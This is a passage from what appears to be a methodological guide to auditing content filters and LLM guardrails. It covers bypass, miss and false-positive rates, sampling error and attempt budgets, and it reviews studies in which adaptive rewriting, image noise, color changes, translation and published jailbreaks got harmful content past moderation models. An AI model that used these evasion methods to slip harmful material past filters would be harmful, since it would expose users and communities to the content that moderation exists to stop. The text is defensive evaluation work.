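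Auditors have good reason to class translation separately from encoding. A program can undo an encoding, but improving a filter's performance in Hindi takes more and better Hindi training data. Millions of people also write in Hindi with no wish to evade anything, and a single bypass rate for "obfuscation" would hide how well the filter works for them.

The same term can also mean different things. Giarrusso and colleagues use "data poisoning" to include leading a model step by step toward a harmful answer within a conversation, while NIST uses it to mean tampering with a model's training data. "Evasion" can also be ambiguous. NIST's index lists it under predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) and lists jailbreaks under generative AI, but a product with a content filter usually contains both kinds of system. The same altered prompt may therefore count as evasion when it passes the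 filter and as a jailbreak when the model answers it.

OWASP's list is much broader because it ranks risks to whole applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The previous edition treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, according to a summary in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response center. The security company Invicti (2026) says that the new edition extends the prompt injection entry to attacks that cross from one medium to another. Most of the seven classes could fall under this one entry when the target is a language model. But a basic job of moderation filters is to catch hateful comments with altered spelling, which aren't prompt injection because they give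 no instructions to a model.

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of attacks on AI systems from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, groups attacks first by the attacker's goal. Its 2026.07 version has 16 top-level goals, called tactics. One covers preparing an attack, including crafting data to feed to a model. Another, "Defense Evasion", covers avoiding detection by AI-based security software such as malware detectors. A translated message and a misspelled one could serve the same goal, so an auditor cannot tell from the tactics alone which versions of a test item to write. The tactics are more useful for describing what happened in a real incident.

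### Why success rates by class can mislead

Published success rates may help decide which classes matter most. To test their taxonomy, Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English. They collected 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, of which 185 succeeded. The success rate was 9.4 percent for encoding and obfuscation, 17.2 percent for the data-poisoning family, and 6.4 percent for requests that used no technique.

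These figures are weak evidence about content filters because the students attacked a language model, not a filter. The students also chose their own techniques and worked on tasks of very different difficulty, one of which had a success rate of 48 percent. A technique could look effective just because students used it on easy tasks. The counts are also small. Students succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations with encoding and 7 of 110 with no technique, a difference that chance could easily produce. A fair comparison would apply every class of alteration to the same set of requests.

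### Checking that the harm survives

An altered item is valid only if it still conveys its harmful content to the reader. If the party message becomes so garbled that nobody can work out the date, letting it through is not a miss. The reader depends on where the filter sits. For a prompt, it is the model that will answer, and for a comment on a public page, it is the people who see it.

Altered items that have lost their harmful meaning are invalid, and counting them can distort the bypass rate. Suppose an auditor alters 100 harmful items that the filter had caught, and the filter now clears 40 of them, a bypass rate of 40 percent. If 20 of the 100 are invalid and 15 of those were among the 40 cleared, the valid result is 25 out of 80, or about 31 percent. Dropping only the invalid items that the filter cleared would give 25 out of 85, or about 29 percent, so the auditor also has to check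 the items the filter blocked.

Human raters can check whether an altered item is still understandable, but they make mistakes in both directions. Someone who has just read the original can often decipher a version that other readers would not understand, so it is better to show raters only the altered item and ask what it says. A rater who does not know the dialect or slang may also call an item harmless when its intended audience would understand it.

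Automatic checks are cheaper. A common one uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the two lists by cosine similarity:

similarity(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *u* and *v* are the embeddings of the original and the altered text, and a result near 1 means that the model treats them as very similar. The score does not always show whether the meaning was preserved. "The party is on Saturday" and "The party is not on Saturday" may score high because they share almost every word. A scrambled message may score low even if its reader can easily restore it. For mechanical changes to spelling or encoding, a program can check more reliably whether anything was lost by reversing the change and comparing the result with the original.

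Auditors can also use a language model to check whether the altered version keeps the original request. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses this check on translated harmful prompts and rejects translations that soften or summarize the request. In a small trial with Amharic, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and a separate automatic check had found accurate. The developers then switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. An auditor relying on the check would have discarded nearly all the valid Amharic items, but without it, some softened translations may get through.

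A model asked to translate a harmful prompt for a test set may refuse, and a refusal left in the set as a harmful item would be mislabeled. One model wrote its refusal in Swahili, the target language, so an English keyword check accepted it as a translated prompt. The developers replaced that check with an embedding comparison against 16 standard refusal phrases. Refusals in various languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so similarity works quite well for the narrower task of telling refusals from translations.

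Someone with a stake in the result should not be the only judge of which test items are valid. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the filter's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors on English benchmarks against their own policy. They decided that 77 percent of the apparent misses were harmless prompts that the benchmarks had labeled harmful, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". They attributed only 3 percent of the apparent false alarms to labeling mistakes. With these corrections, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5 to 3.1 percent.

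Many of those corrections may be right, but the procedure could only improve the score. The developers reviewed only cases where the filter disagreed with the benchmark. If some of the prompts that both called harmful were harmless too, correcting their labels would have added false positives. The developers describe the corrected figures as conservative because they did not review every error, but that does not account for cases where the filter and the benchmark were both wrong. A fairer review would also include a random sample of the filter's apparent successes and hide its verdicts from the reviewers.

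### Harmless items in the same wrapping

A filter can flag altered harmful items because of the alteration rather than the harmful content. To detect this, an auditor makes the same alteration to harmless items and compares the share flagged among harmful and harmless items, each in original and altered form. Suppose a filter flags 90 of 100 harmful requests written as stories. If it also flags 88 percent of harmless requests written as stories, but only 5 percent of the same requests in their original form, most of its apparent success comes from flagging the story format.

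The harmless items should match the harmful ones in topic, vocabulary and length as closely as possible. If the harmful stories are about poison and the harmless ones are about gardening, the filter could separate them by topic alone.

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies this idea in training. Its developers wrote a set of policies with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they created a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the intent to a legitimate one, such as legal, historical or clinical interest. For example, a question about how investigators detect arson shares many words with a request for help committing it. The developers then gave both sides of each pair the same wrappers, including role-play, claims of authority, and changes of spelling or format, so that the wrapper would not indicate the label.

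To avoid contamination, they also kept every version of a prompt, including its harmless counterpart and all its translations, together in either the training data or the test data. Auditors need similar care when they count results. A filter that fails on one request may also fail on twenty altered versions of it, so those versions should not be counted as twenty independent tests.

For an early version of the filter, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the filter learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

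Balanced training did not solve the problem for every language. The table gives the error rates for the smaller model, in percent.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 |
| Languages in Arabic script | 22.9 | 2.0 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| South Asian (Indic) | 68.5 | 5.8 |
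| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 |

In their discussion, the developers compare these groups with an English false positive rate of 4.3 percent, which comes from a different set of benchmarks, and conclude that the filter does much worse on every group than on English. Their own table gives 22.1 percent for English. If that figure comes from the same test as the other rows, the filter treats Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script prompts about as well as English ones, and the serious problem is confined to South and Southeast Asian languages.

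The developers attribute that problem partly to a shortage of harmful examples, saying that these two groups have the smallest harmful shares in the training data, at 28.7 and 30.1 percent. But their own figures show lower shares for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4 percent, and for the European group, at 26.7 percent, where the filter makes far fewer mistakes. The cause therefore remains unclear. The scores also combine all types of wrapper, so they do not show how much the paired training helped against any one type.

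Paired controls would also help interpret an experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to detect jailbreak attempts in 91 conversations where the jailbreak had succeeded. GPT-5 detected 65.9 percent of the attempts without special instructions and 78.0 percent when its instructions included their taxonomy of jailbreak techniques. Because none of the 91 conversations was harmless, these results can't show whether the taxonomy made GPT-5 better at recognizing jailbreaks or just more likely to flag any conversation.

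The right verdict on a repackaged harmless item depends on what the filter is for. A content filter should pass a harmless question written in an odd format. A detector built to find attempts to trick the model may reasonably flag the same question for its format. A deployer may also reject all encoded text, since a bakery's customers, for example, have little reason to send any to its chatbot. That can be a sensible rule, but the auditor should report it as a rule about format and not credit the filter with detecting harm.

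### What a taxonomy leaves out

A taxonomy lists only alterations that somebody has already thought of. Vassilev and colleagues say their terms and definitions are not meant to be exhaustive, and NIST describes the taxonomy as covering the "most widely studied and effective attacks". An alteration may therefore be missing simply because few people have studied it. Giarrusso and colleagues put 51 conversations that did not fit their seven families into an extra category. These conversations relied mainly on automatically discovered triggers and had the highest success rate of any category, at 23.5 percent.

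Records of real incidents can reveal some gaps, but they are incomplete. For its 2026 list, OWASP compared a vote by practitioners with a collection of security incidents, and Invicti reports that the two differed in places. Prompt injection ranked first even though few cases had been recorded, according to the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The practitioners may have overestimated the risk, or successful attacks may often go unnoticed. A collection of known incidents is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

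A filter that handles each class of evasion separately may still fail when they are combined. For example, it might handle Italian text and photographed text but fail on a photograph of an Italian invitation. Most of the conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected had more than one label. Seven classes can be combined in 127 ways, counting each class on its own, and each class contains many variations. No audit can test every combination, so auditors should preferably start with those that real users are likely to produce.

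The labels are not always easy to apply. When Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 their taxonomy and asked it to name the techniques in a conversation, it identified on average only 26 percent of the technique families that human annotators had marked. Two auditors could sort the same test items differently and publish different bypass rates for the same class. Auditors should therefore publish their definitions and the number of items in each class, with a separate count for items that fit none. If they tested spelling, paraphrase and four languages, they can report how the filter handled those, but they have no basis for calling it "robust to evasion" in general.

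## Measuring how robust a filter is

Once an auditor has valid test items, measuring robustness mostly involves counting the filter's verdicts. The auditor sends the filter each harmful item in its original and altered forms, along with harmless items. Three rates summarize the results. Each is a share of a different group of items, so quoting only one can mislead.

### Three rates

Suppose the auditor has *N* harmful items and the filter misses *M* of them in their original form. After alteration, it clears *B* of the items it had flagged. It also flags *A* of *H* harmless items. Then:

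- baseline miss rate: *m* = *M* / *N*
- bypass rate: *b* = *B* / (*N* − *M*)
- false positive rate: *f* = *A* / *H*

The bypass rate leaves out items that the filter missed before they were altered, because the alteration did not cause those misses. For example, if a filter misses 40 of 100 harmful items, it will miss the same 40 after an alteration that changes nothing. Dividing those misses by all 100 items would give the alteration a success rate of 40 percent. The bypass rate is zero, because the filter still flags the other 60.

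But a filter can also get a low bypass rate by flagging very little. If it catches only the 10 most blatant items and still catches them after alteration, its bypass rate is zero and it misses 90 percent of the harm. The auditor should therefore also report the total miss rate on altered items:

*t* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*b*

This formula assumes that items missed at baseline stay missed. But an alteration can raise a missed item's score above the threshold, so it is better to send altered versions of those items too and count the misses directly.

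### One color change, three image filters

*Old Tricks, New Models*, an audit from July 2026, shows how much the choice of rate matters. The researchers sent about 600,000 queries to image filters from Amazon (Rekognition), Google (Cloud SafeSearch) and OpenAI (omni-moderation). They compared all three on 1,000 pornographic images and used each filter's verdict on the unaltered image as the baseline, because dataset labels do not always match vendors' policies.

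The table gives the results for one fixed color change. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures, assuming that images missed at baseline are still missed after the change.

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in original form | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Missed in original form | 38 | 15 | 88 |
| Bypass rate | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Flagged, then cleared | 423 | 62 | 74 |
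| Total misses after the change | 461 | 77 | 162 |

Google's and OpenAI's filters have similar bypass rates, but OpenAI's misses more than twice as many images, mainly because it missed more of the originals. Amazon's filter did better than OpenAI's on the original images but misses nearly three times as many after the color change. A buyer who saw only the baseline results would have wrongly ranked Amazon's filter above OpenAI's for this kind of material. Two other fixed color changes had much smaller effects, with bypass rates between 0.81 and 4.17 percent, so Amazon's result does not mean that its filter fails on altered colors in general.

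Too much added noise makes an image unrecognizable, so the researchers limited it using a score called MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), which compares the structure of two images at several resolutions and equals 1 when they are identical. For each image, they took the most heavily altered version tested that still scored at or above a chosen minimum and recorded whether the filter flagged it. With a minimum of 0.6, one kind of noise had a bypass rate of 45.53 percent for Amazon, 31.68 percent for Google and 30.37 percent for OpenAI. Google's and OpenAI's filters, which had mostly withstood the color change, therefore failed to flag noisy versions of almost a third of the images they had originally flagged.

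In a separate test of OpenAI's filter, the researchers dropped the minimum MS-SSIM score and tried every strength. With another kind of added noise, the filter cleared every flagged image at one or more strengths. This is weak evidence about robustness, because some of the images may have been too damaged to recognize. A minimum score only partly guards against this, because MS-SSIM measures visual structure, not whether a viewer can still tell what the image shows. The researchers also did not apply the minimum to the fixed color changes.

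They compared types of harm only on OpenAI's filter, because it is free to use. The color change that got 8.11 percent of the flagged pornographic images past the filter did the same for 34.66 percent of the 704 images flagged in a set covering sexual content, violence and self-harm. Averaged over all the alterations, self-harm images in this second set got through most often, followed by sexual images, while violent images usually got through least often. Some of the gap between the two sets may come from borderline images, which fall below the threshold after a small drop in score. The filter's scores on the original images would show how many were borderline.

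The same color change also removed the flags from 21.47 percent of 1,337 flagged images from a collection called Hateful Memes. OpenAI's filter does not check images for hate, so it must have flagged those memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content. The figure therefore measures how robust those other flags are on memes, not how well the filter detects hate.

The comparison between vendors has two larger weaknesses. First, the researchers did not match the thresholds. They counted an Amazon image as flagged if the filter returned any label, a Google image if a category was at least "likely", and an OpenAI image if the filter's overall flag was true. Second, they did not measure false positives, although the dataset behind the 1,000 images includes non-pornographic pictures. Google's filter may be the most robust of the three, or it may flag more of everything. To find out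 which, an auditor could set each filter's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless images, say 1 percent, and then compare the misses.

### Sampling error

A bypass rate is an estimate from a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, the standard error is:

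SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it. For the color change, the interval is 4.8 to 7.8 percent for Google's bypass rate and 6.3 to 9.9 percent for OpenAI's. The measured rates differ by 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The difference in total misses is 8.5 points, with an interval of roughly 5.7 to 11.3, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

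The formula fails when the auditor finds no bypasses, because it gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. It is better to calculate the highest true bypass rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of finding none. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no bypasses in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. With no bypasses in 300 tries, the true rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, a filter that checks a million altered items would let about 10,000 through.

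*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate the cost of attacking AI models. For some systems, none of the attacks tested worked universally, so the paper gives a lower bound. With 95 percent confidence, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal attack on those systems, if one exists. The bound assumes that the attacker tries candidates from a similar pool one at a time, so someone with a better idea might spend less.

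These calculations also require the tries to be independent, and altered versions of one request are not. Suppose the 300 tries were 15 requests in 20 versions each. If the filter treats all versions of a request alike, the auditor really has 15 observations, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 18 percent. Real filters fall somewhere in between. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how far results within each group move together:

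SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here *s* is an item's result (1 for a bypass, 0 otherwise), *s̄* is the average result, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items from the same group. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on a test with the same mathematics questions in several languages, and about three times on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

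Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that reported standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. The paper avoids one cause by repeatedly sampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of sampling paraphrases separately. An auditor can do the same with harmful requests and their altered versions.

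### Comparing filters on the same items

When two filters receive the same items, the auditor can compare them item by item. Some items are hard for every filter, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty from the noise. In Miller's formula, the standard error of the difference between filters A and B is:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*ρ* SE_A SE_B )

The term *ρ* is the correlation between the filters' results. The more the filters overlap in which items are hard for them, the smaller the error becomes, with no extra queries.

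In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks on a language model succeeded 74 percent of the time with no safeguard and 65 percent of the time with one particular safeguard, over 300 attempts each. A safeguard can have an effect even when the two confidence intervals overlap, as they do slightly here (69 to 79 percent and 59 to 70 percent). When the attempts are matched one to one, 43 attacks succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 succeeded only with it. If the safeguard made no difference, each of those 58 would be equally likely to fall in either group. In that case, the probability of a split at least this uneven is 0.0003, by an exact McNemar test. The 300 attempts pool three repeats of the same tests, so they are not fully independent and the real probability is probably somewhat higher, but the safeguard still very likely had a modest effect.

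Bypass rates are awkward to use in a paired comparison of two filters, because each filter's rate covers only the items it flagged. The auditor could restrict the comparison to items both filters flagged, but this discards the items that only one filter caught. Comparing total misses on the full set of altered items avoids the problem, since both filters then have the same denominator.

### The best of many attempts

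Auditors usually try several alterations, and the way they combine the results can matter more than the filter. One option is to count an item as a bypass if any of *K* attempts gets it through. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how unequal numbers of tries can distort research on language models. One published comparison reported a success rate of 89 percent for one method, based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and 31 percent for its rival, based on a single response. A method with a 1 percent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98 percent of the time, so much of the gap could come from the number of tries.

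Attack rankings can even reverse when the test setup changes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on 50 harmful requests. A fictional-frame attack scored 32 percent with one response per request, and a repeated-rewording attack scored 64 percent with up to 25. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses, the fictional-frame attack scored 66 percent and the rewording attack scored 16 percent. They also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

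Unlike language models, many content filters give the same input the same score every time, so resending an unchanged item achieves nothing and each new attempt has to alter the item in a new way. If one alteration of an item fails, others also tend to fail. Suppose filters A and B each let through 10 of 100 altered items on a single attempt. Filter A lets through the same 10 items whatever the alteration, while filter B has an independent 10 percent chance of letting each item through at each new attempt. After 20 attempts per item, A has still let through 10 items and B has let through about 88. A test with one attempt per item can't distinguish these filters. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models, where changing how the model sampled its responses left the single-try success rate at about 20 percent over most of the range but raised the rate for the best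 of 49 tries.

A separate bias appears when the auditor tests many alterations and publishes only the most successful. Suppose 20 alterations all have a true bypass rate of 10 percent, and the auditor tries each on 100 items. By chance, the highest of the 20 measured rates will average about 16 percent. The auditor can correct for this by retesting that alteration on new items, or at least publish all 20 results.

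A determined user can try many alterations and needs only one to work, so the rate at which at least one attempt succeeds may describe the threat from such a user better than an average does. But this rate should not be compared with a single-attempt rate, and the auditor has to state how many attempts it includes.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, such as the audit of the three image filters, the auditor can choose every input before seeing any verdict. Fixed tests are easy to repeat, and every filter gets the same inputs. In adaptive testing, the auditor uses the filter's earlier responses to choose each new input, as someone might reword a blocked post and try again.

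Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of test on the same material in *EvoHarmBench*. They collected 5,002 harmful Chinese texts from online platforms, in five categories including gambling, pornography and abuse. They used seven large language models as moderators, giving each the same instructions in both tests. In the fixed test, the moderators missed 38.4 percent of the texts on average. After 12 rounds of adaptive rewriting, 80.3 percent got through with their harmful meaning still recognizable, according to an automatic check. The rate rose mostly in the early rounds and then leveled off.

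Both figures are shares of all 5,002 texts, so neither is a bypass rate. If the texts missed in the fixed test stayed missed, adaptive rewriting got about 68 percent of the flagged texts past the filter. The 38.4 percent is also probably higher than the miss rate would be on ordinary harmful content. The researchers chose texts that had already got past a platform's moderation and that people had later reported, so even the "original" texts were evasive.

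The 80.3 percent success rate is somewhat biased upward because the testing system kept a new rewriting approach only if it did better on the same texts that determined the final score. The same approaches would probably do less well on new texts. People also checked 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator, and judged that 84 percent of the counted successes were still harmful, as were 77 percent of the rewrites that the automatic check had rejected. These figures alone do not establish Jian and colleagues' conclusion that their rate is a conservative lower bound. If the same error rates apply to the seven large models, removing the false successes lowers 80.3 percent to about 67 percent. Adding back the wrongly rejected rewrites could raise it to 82.5 percent at most, and only if every text not counted as a success had also passed the moderator.

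The results of an adaptive test also depend heavily on the person or model doing the adapting. Jian and colleagues tested one moderator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three different language models writing the new versions. The share that got through was 73.0 percent with the original rewriting model, 39.9 percent with the second and 12.3 percent with the third, which mostly refused or produced harmless text. In the fixed test, 37.1 percent had got through. An adaptive test with an unsuitable rewriting model can therefore make a filter look better than a fixed test does, so a low share getting through is reassuring only if the auditor shows that the person or model doing the adapting was capable.

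Rewrites developed against one moderator also got past others, though less often. In a sample of 1,000 final rewrites for each of three moderators, 49 to 55 percent got past a different moderator, compared with 72 to 77 percent for the one they were developed against. An auditor could reuse the rewrites from an adaptive test as a fixed test for other filters, which would be easier to run but would underestimate how often rewrites adapted to those filters could get through.

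The experiment tested general language models with moderation instructions, not commercial filters, and used only Chinese texts. The moderators also gave reasons for their verdicts, which the testing system used to revise its approach. A commercial filter that returns only "flagged" or "not flagged" would give a tester less information. The increase may therefore differ in size for commercial filters. But the moderators and their instructions were the same in both tests, so the experiment shows that a fixed test can greatly understate what a persistent and capable user could get through.

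### Stating the attempt budget

Every result from repeated attempts needs to state the attempt budget, which is the number of tries the tester may make on each item. A bypass rate of 20 percent after three attempts indicates a much weaker filter than 20 percent after 300. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard success rate counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget. The paper proposes a single score that deducts credit for each additional query. This is convenient for ranking, but the score depends on how steeply the formula penalizes extra queries, and readers may reasonably want different penalties.

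Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve that shows the success rate at each number of attempts. This is more useful to deployers because they can find the rate that applies to their product. If the product suspends accounts after five blocked messages, they can read the curve at five attempts. If it allows unlimited anonymous queries, they should look at the highest number of attempts tested. The curve also shows whether the rate had leveled off or was still rising when the auditor stopped.

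So that someone else can repeat the test, the auditor should record the number of attempts, whether the tester saw scores, verdicts or reasons, which model or people wrote the new versions, and when the tester gave up on an item. Filters under comparison should get the same testing budget. If one filter faces 12 rounds of adaptation and another faces a fixed list, the auditor cannot attribute the difference in results to the filters.

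### The cost of strictness

A vendor can nearly always lower the bypass rate by making the filter stricter, so a robustness result means little without the false positive rate. The comparison by Kumar and colleagues includes two commercial filters at opposite extremes of this trade-off. The comparison's main measure is the weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items, weighted by the number of each.

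| | Harmful prompts (SAGE) | Harmless prompts (Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 0.922 | 0.112 |

These F1 scores can be converted to percentages of prompts if each set contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, as the descriptions suggest. The share that the filter classified correctly is then F1 / (2 − F1). On that assumption, Azure flagged about 0.5 percent of the harmful prompts and about 1 percent of the harmless ones, while Bedrock flagged about 86 percent of the harmful prompts and about 94 percent of the harmless ones.

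Bedrock's result also depends heavily on which harmless requests are used in the test. Its false positive rate, converted in the same way, was only about 4 percent on another set of ordinary requests.

Llama Guard, another filter in the table by Kumar and colleagues, avoids both extremes. It scored 0.897 on the harmful set and 0.972 on the harmless one, which converts to catching about 81 percent of the harmful prompts and flagging about 5 percent of the harmless ones. This result complicates their claim that less harm always brings more false alarms, more delay or less usefulness, which the two extremes alone might seem to support. Llama Guard was slower than Bedrock, at roughly one second or more per prompt against 0.2, so delay may have been part of the trade-off.

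Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when harmful content is rare. Suppose a service handles 100,000 items a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90 percent of harmful items and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful items and 999 harmless ones. Only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. In general, if *π* is the share of all items that are harmful and *d* is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, then:

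share of flags that are correct = *πd* / ( *πd* + (1 − *π*)*f* )

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, 99 percent of the same filter's flags would be correct. Many benchmarks are balanced like this. A deployer should use them to measure the miss rate and the false positive rate, but recalculate the share of correct flags from the product's own traffic.

Evasion worsens the ratio of correct flags to false ones. If the people posting harmful items all use an alteration with a 44 percent bypass rate, the filter catches about 50 of the 100 harmful items and still flags 999 harmless ones. If the vendor responds with a stricter threshold that catches 10 more harmful items but doubles the false positive rate to 2 percent, the service wrongly flags another 999 items a day, about 100 for each additional harmful item caught. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the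 item to a reviewer and the harm is severe, but it is much harder to justify if every flag blocks a customer.

Because harmless items are so numerous, a small error in the measured false positive rate also causes a large error in the predicted number of false flags. If an auditor tests 1,000 harmless items and the filter flags 10, the measured rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. For this service, that is roughly 500 to 1,800 false flags a day. A closer estimate requires testing many thousands of harmless items, far more than most robustness tests include.

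## Testing filters inside working products

An error rate measured on a filter alone is not enough to predict how often a product that uses the filter will cause harm. When the filter misses a harmful prompt, the model may refuse to answer or a second filter may block the reply. A product can also be less safe than the filter's error rate suggests, for example because the deployer has loosened the threshold.

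### From a missed prompt to a harmful answer

If a product checks both prompts and answers, a harmful answer reaches the user only when every layer fails in turn:

P(harmful answer delivered) = P(input filter passes the prompt) × P(model complies | prompt passed) × P(output filter passes the answer | model complied)

Suppose the input filter misses 20 percent of harmful prompts, the model complies with 10 percent of those, and the output filter misses half of the resulting answers. Then 1 percent of harmful prompts lead to a harmful answer. If the deployer loosens the input filter's threshold so that it misses 40 percent, and the extra prompts resemble the others, the rate doubles to 2 percent even though the filter is the same.

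When a product has three filter layers in sequence, the second and third receive only the items that passed the layer before, so an auditor can't measure each layer's failure rate separately and multiply the results. Suppose each layer, tested separately on the same 1,000 harmful prompts, misses 100. If the failures are independent, about one prompt gets past all three layers. If every layer misses the same 100 prompts, all 100 get through. To find the real number, the auditor has to send the prompts through the whole pipeline and record what each layer did.

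A game chat or comment section has no model that might refuse, so any message the filter misses appears on other people's screens unless another filter or a moderator removes it.

### Published jailbreaks against six filters

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, built such pipelines in the laboratory. They applied ten published jailbreak techniques to 417 harmful prompts and tested them against seven language models. They ran six filters on the prompts, five of which also checked the models' answers. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, so the researchers suggest that earlier studies, which tested models without filters, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

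They also tested the filters on the harmful prompts in plain form and on 417 harmless prompts about the same topics:

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged | Plain harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 5% | 23% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 4% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 53% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 3% |
| o3 | 14% | 1% |

The filters that caught the most jailbreaks were PromptGuard, a jailbreak detector from Meta, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used here as a filter. But PromptGuard also flagged every harmless prompt, so its detections are not evidence that it can recognize a jailbreak. The main finding therefore depends largely on o3's results. With GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o as the target, o3 let through at most 6 percent of the prompts from any technique. But it took about seven seconds per item, compared with half a second for OpenAI's moderation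 endpoint, and a deployer might not accept that delay on every message.

A low detection rate on answers does not necessarily mean that the filter failed, because the model may have given few harmful answers. For one technique, OpenAI's filter flagged only 5 percent of GPT-4o's answers, but GPT-4o had given a harmful answer only 5 percent of the time.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. In one test, OpenAI's filter reportedly caught 57 percent of the prompts at the input, so at most 43 percent could have got past both stages, but the reported figure is 50 percent. Small differences between filters are therefore not credible, though the large ones still are.

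Researchers reported at the AAAI-26 artificial intelligence conference that a staged adaptive attack beat a layered research pipeline on 71 percent of harmful queries. This is compatible with the result from Xin and colleagues, because a system can stop most ready-made attacks and still fail against someone who keeps adjusting to it, as in Jian and colleagues' fixed and adaptive tests of moderation models. Xin and colleagues ran each technique as published, and most were designed to overcome a model's refusals. Some adapt to the model's replies, but they did not adapt to the filters' decisions, and a limit on queries ruled out extensive attempts.

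Counting a technique as caught if at least one of six filters recognizes it also overstates a product's protection, because a deployer chooses one or two filters in advance. A technique that only the other filters recognize gets through.

### One model behind three platforms' filters

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large cloud platforms, which it does not name. It comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The team finished testing before March 10, 2025. It put the same language model behind all three filters and aimed for the strictest setting on each. For harmful prompts, it used 123 from JailbreakBench that had worked as jailbreaks before.

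| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked at input, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Jailbreak prompts blocked at input, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmful answers delivered with only the output filter on, of 123 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Platform 1's input filter is by far the weakest. Palo Alto Networks lists 51 prompts that it missed, but only five of them produced harmful answers. The prompts that the other two input filters missed produced none. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreak prompts without help from a filter, so a deployer who put Platform 1's filter in front of a more compliant model could get far worse results.

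The refusals also left only 14 prompts for testing the output filters. Platform 2's filter caught 13 of the harmful answers and Platform 3's caught eight, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. To test an output filter properly, an auditor needs a model that complies more often or a collection of harmful answers to send directly to the filter.

Platform 3's strict input filter blocked 131 harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions, and caught only two more jailbreak prompts than Platform 2's. On this evidence, a deployer would have had little reason to prefer it.

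The settings are harder to verify. Palo Alto Networks says that where a platform offered "low", "medium" and "high", the team chose "low" because it usually means the filter blocks even low-risk content. At AWS, however, "low" is the loosest setting. Since the platforms are anonymous, readers cannot rule out that the team tested one of them at its weakest setting. The counts also have discrepancies. Platform 1's blocked and missed prompts add up to 116, not 123, and two tables give very different totals for the output filters, apparently because the input filters were on for one table and off for the other.

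### Chatbots tested through the API and the app

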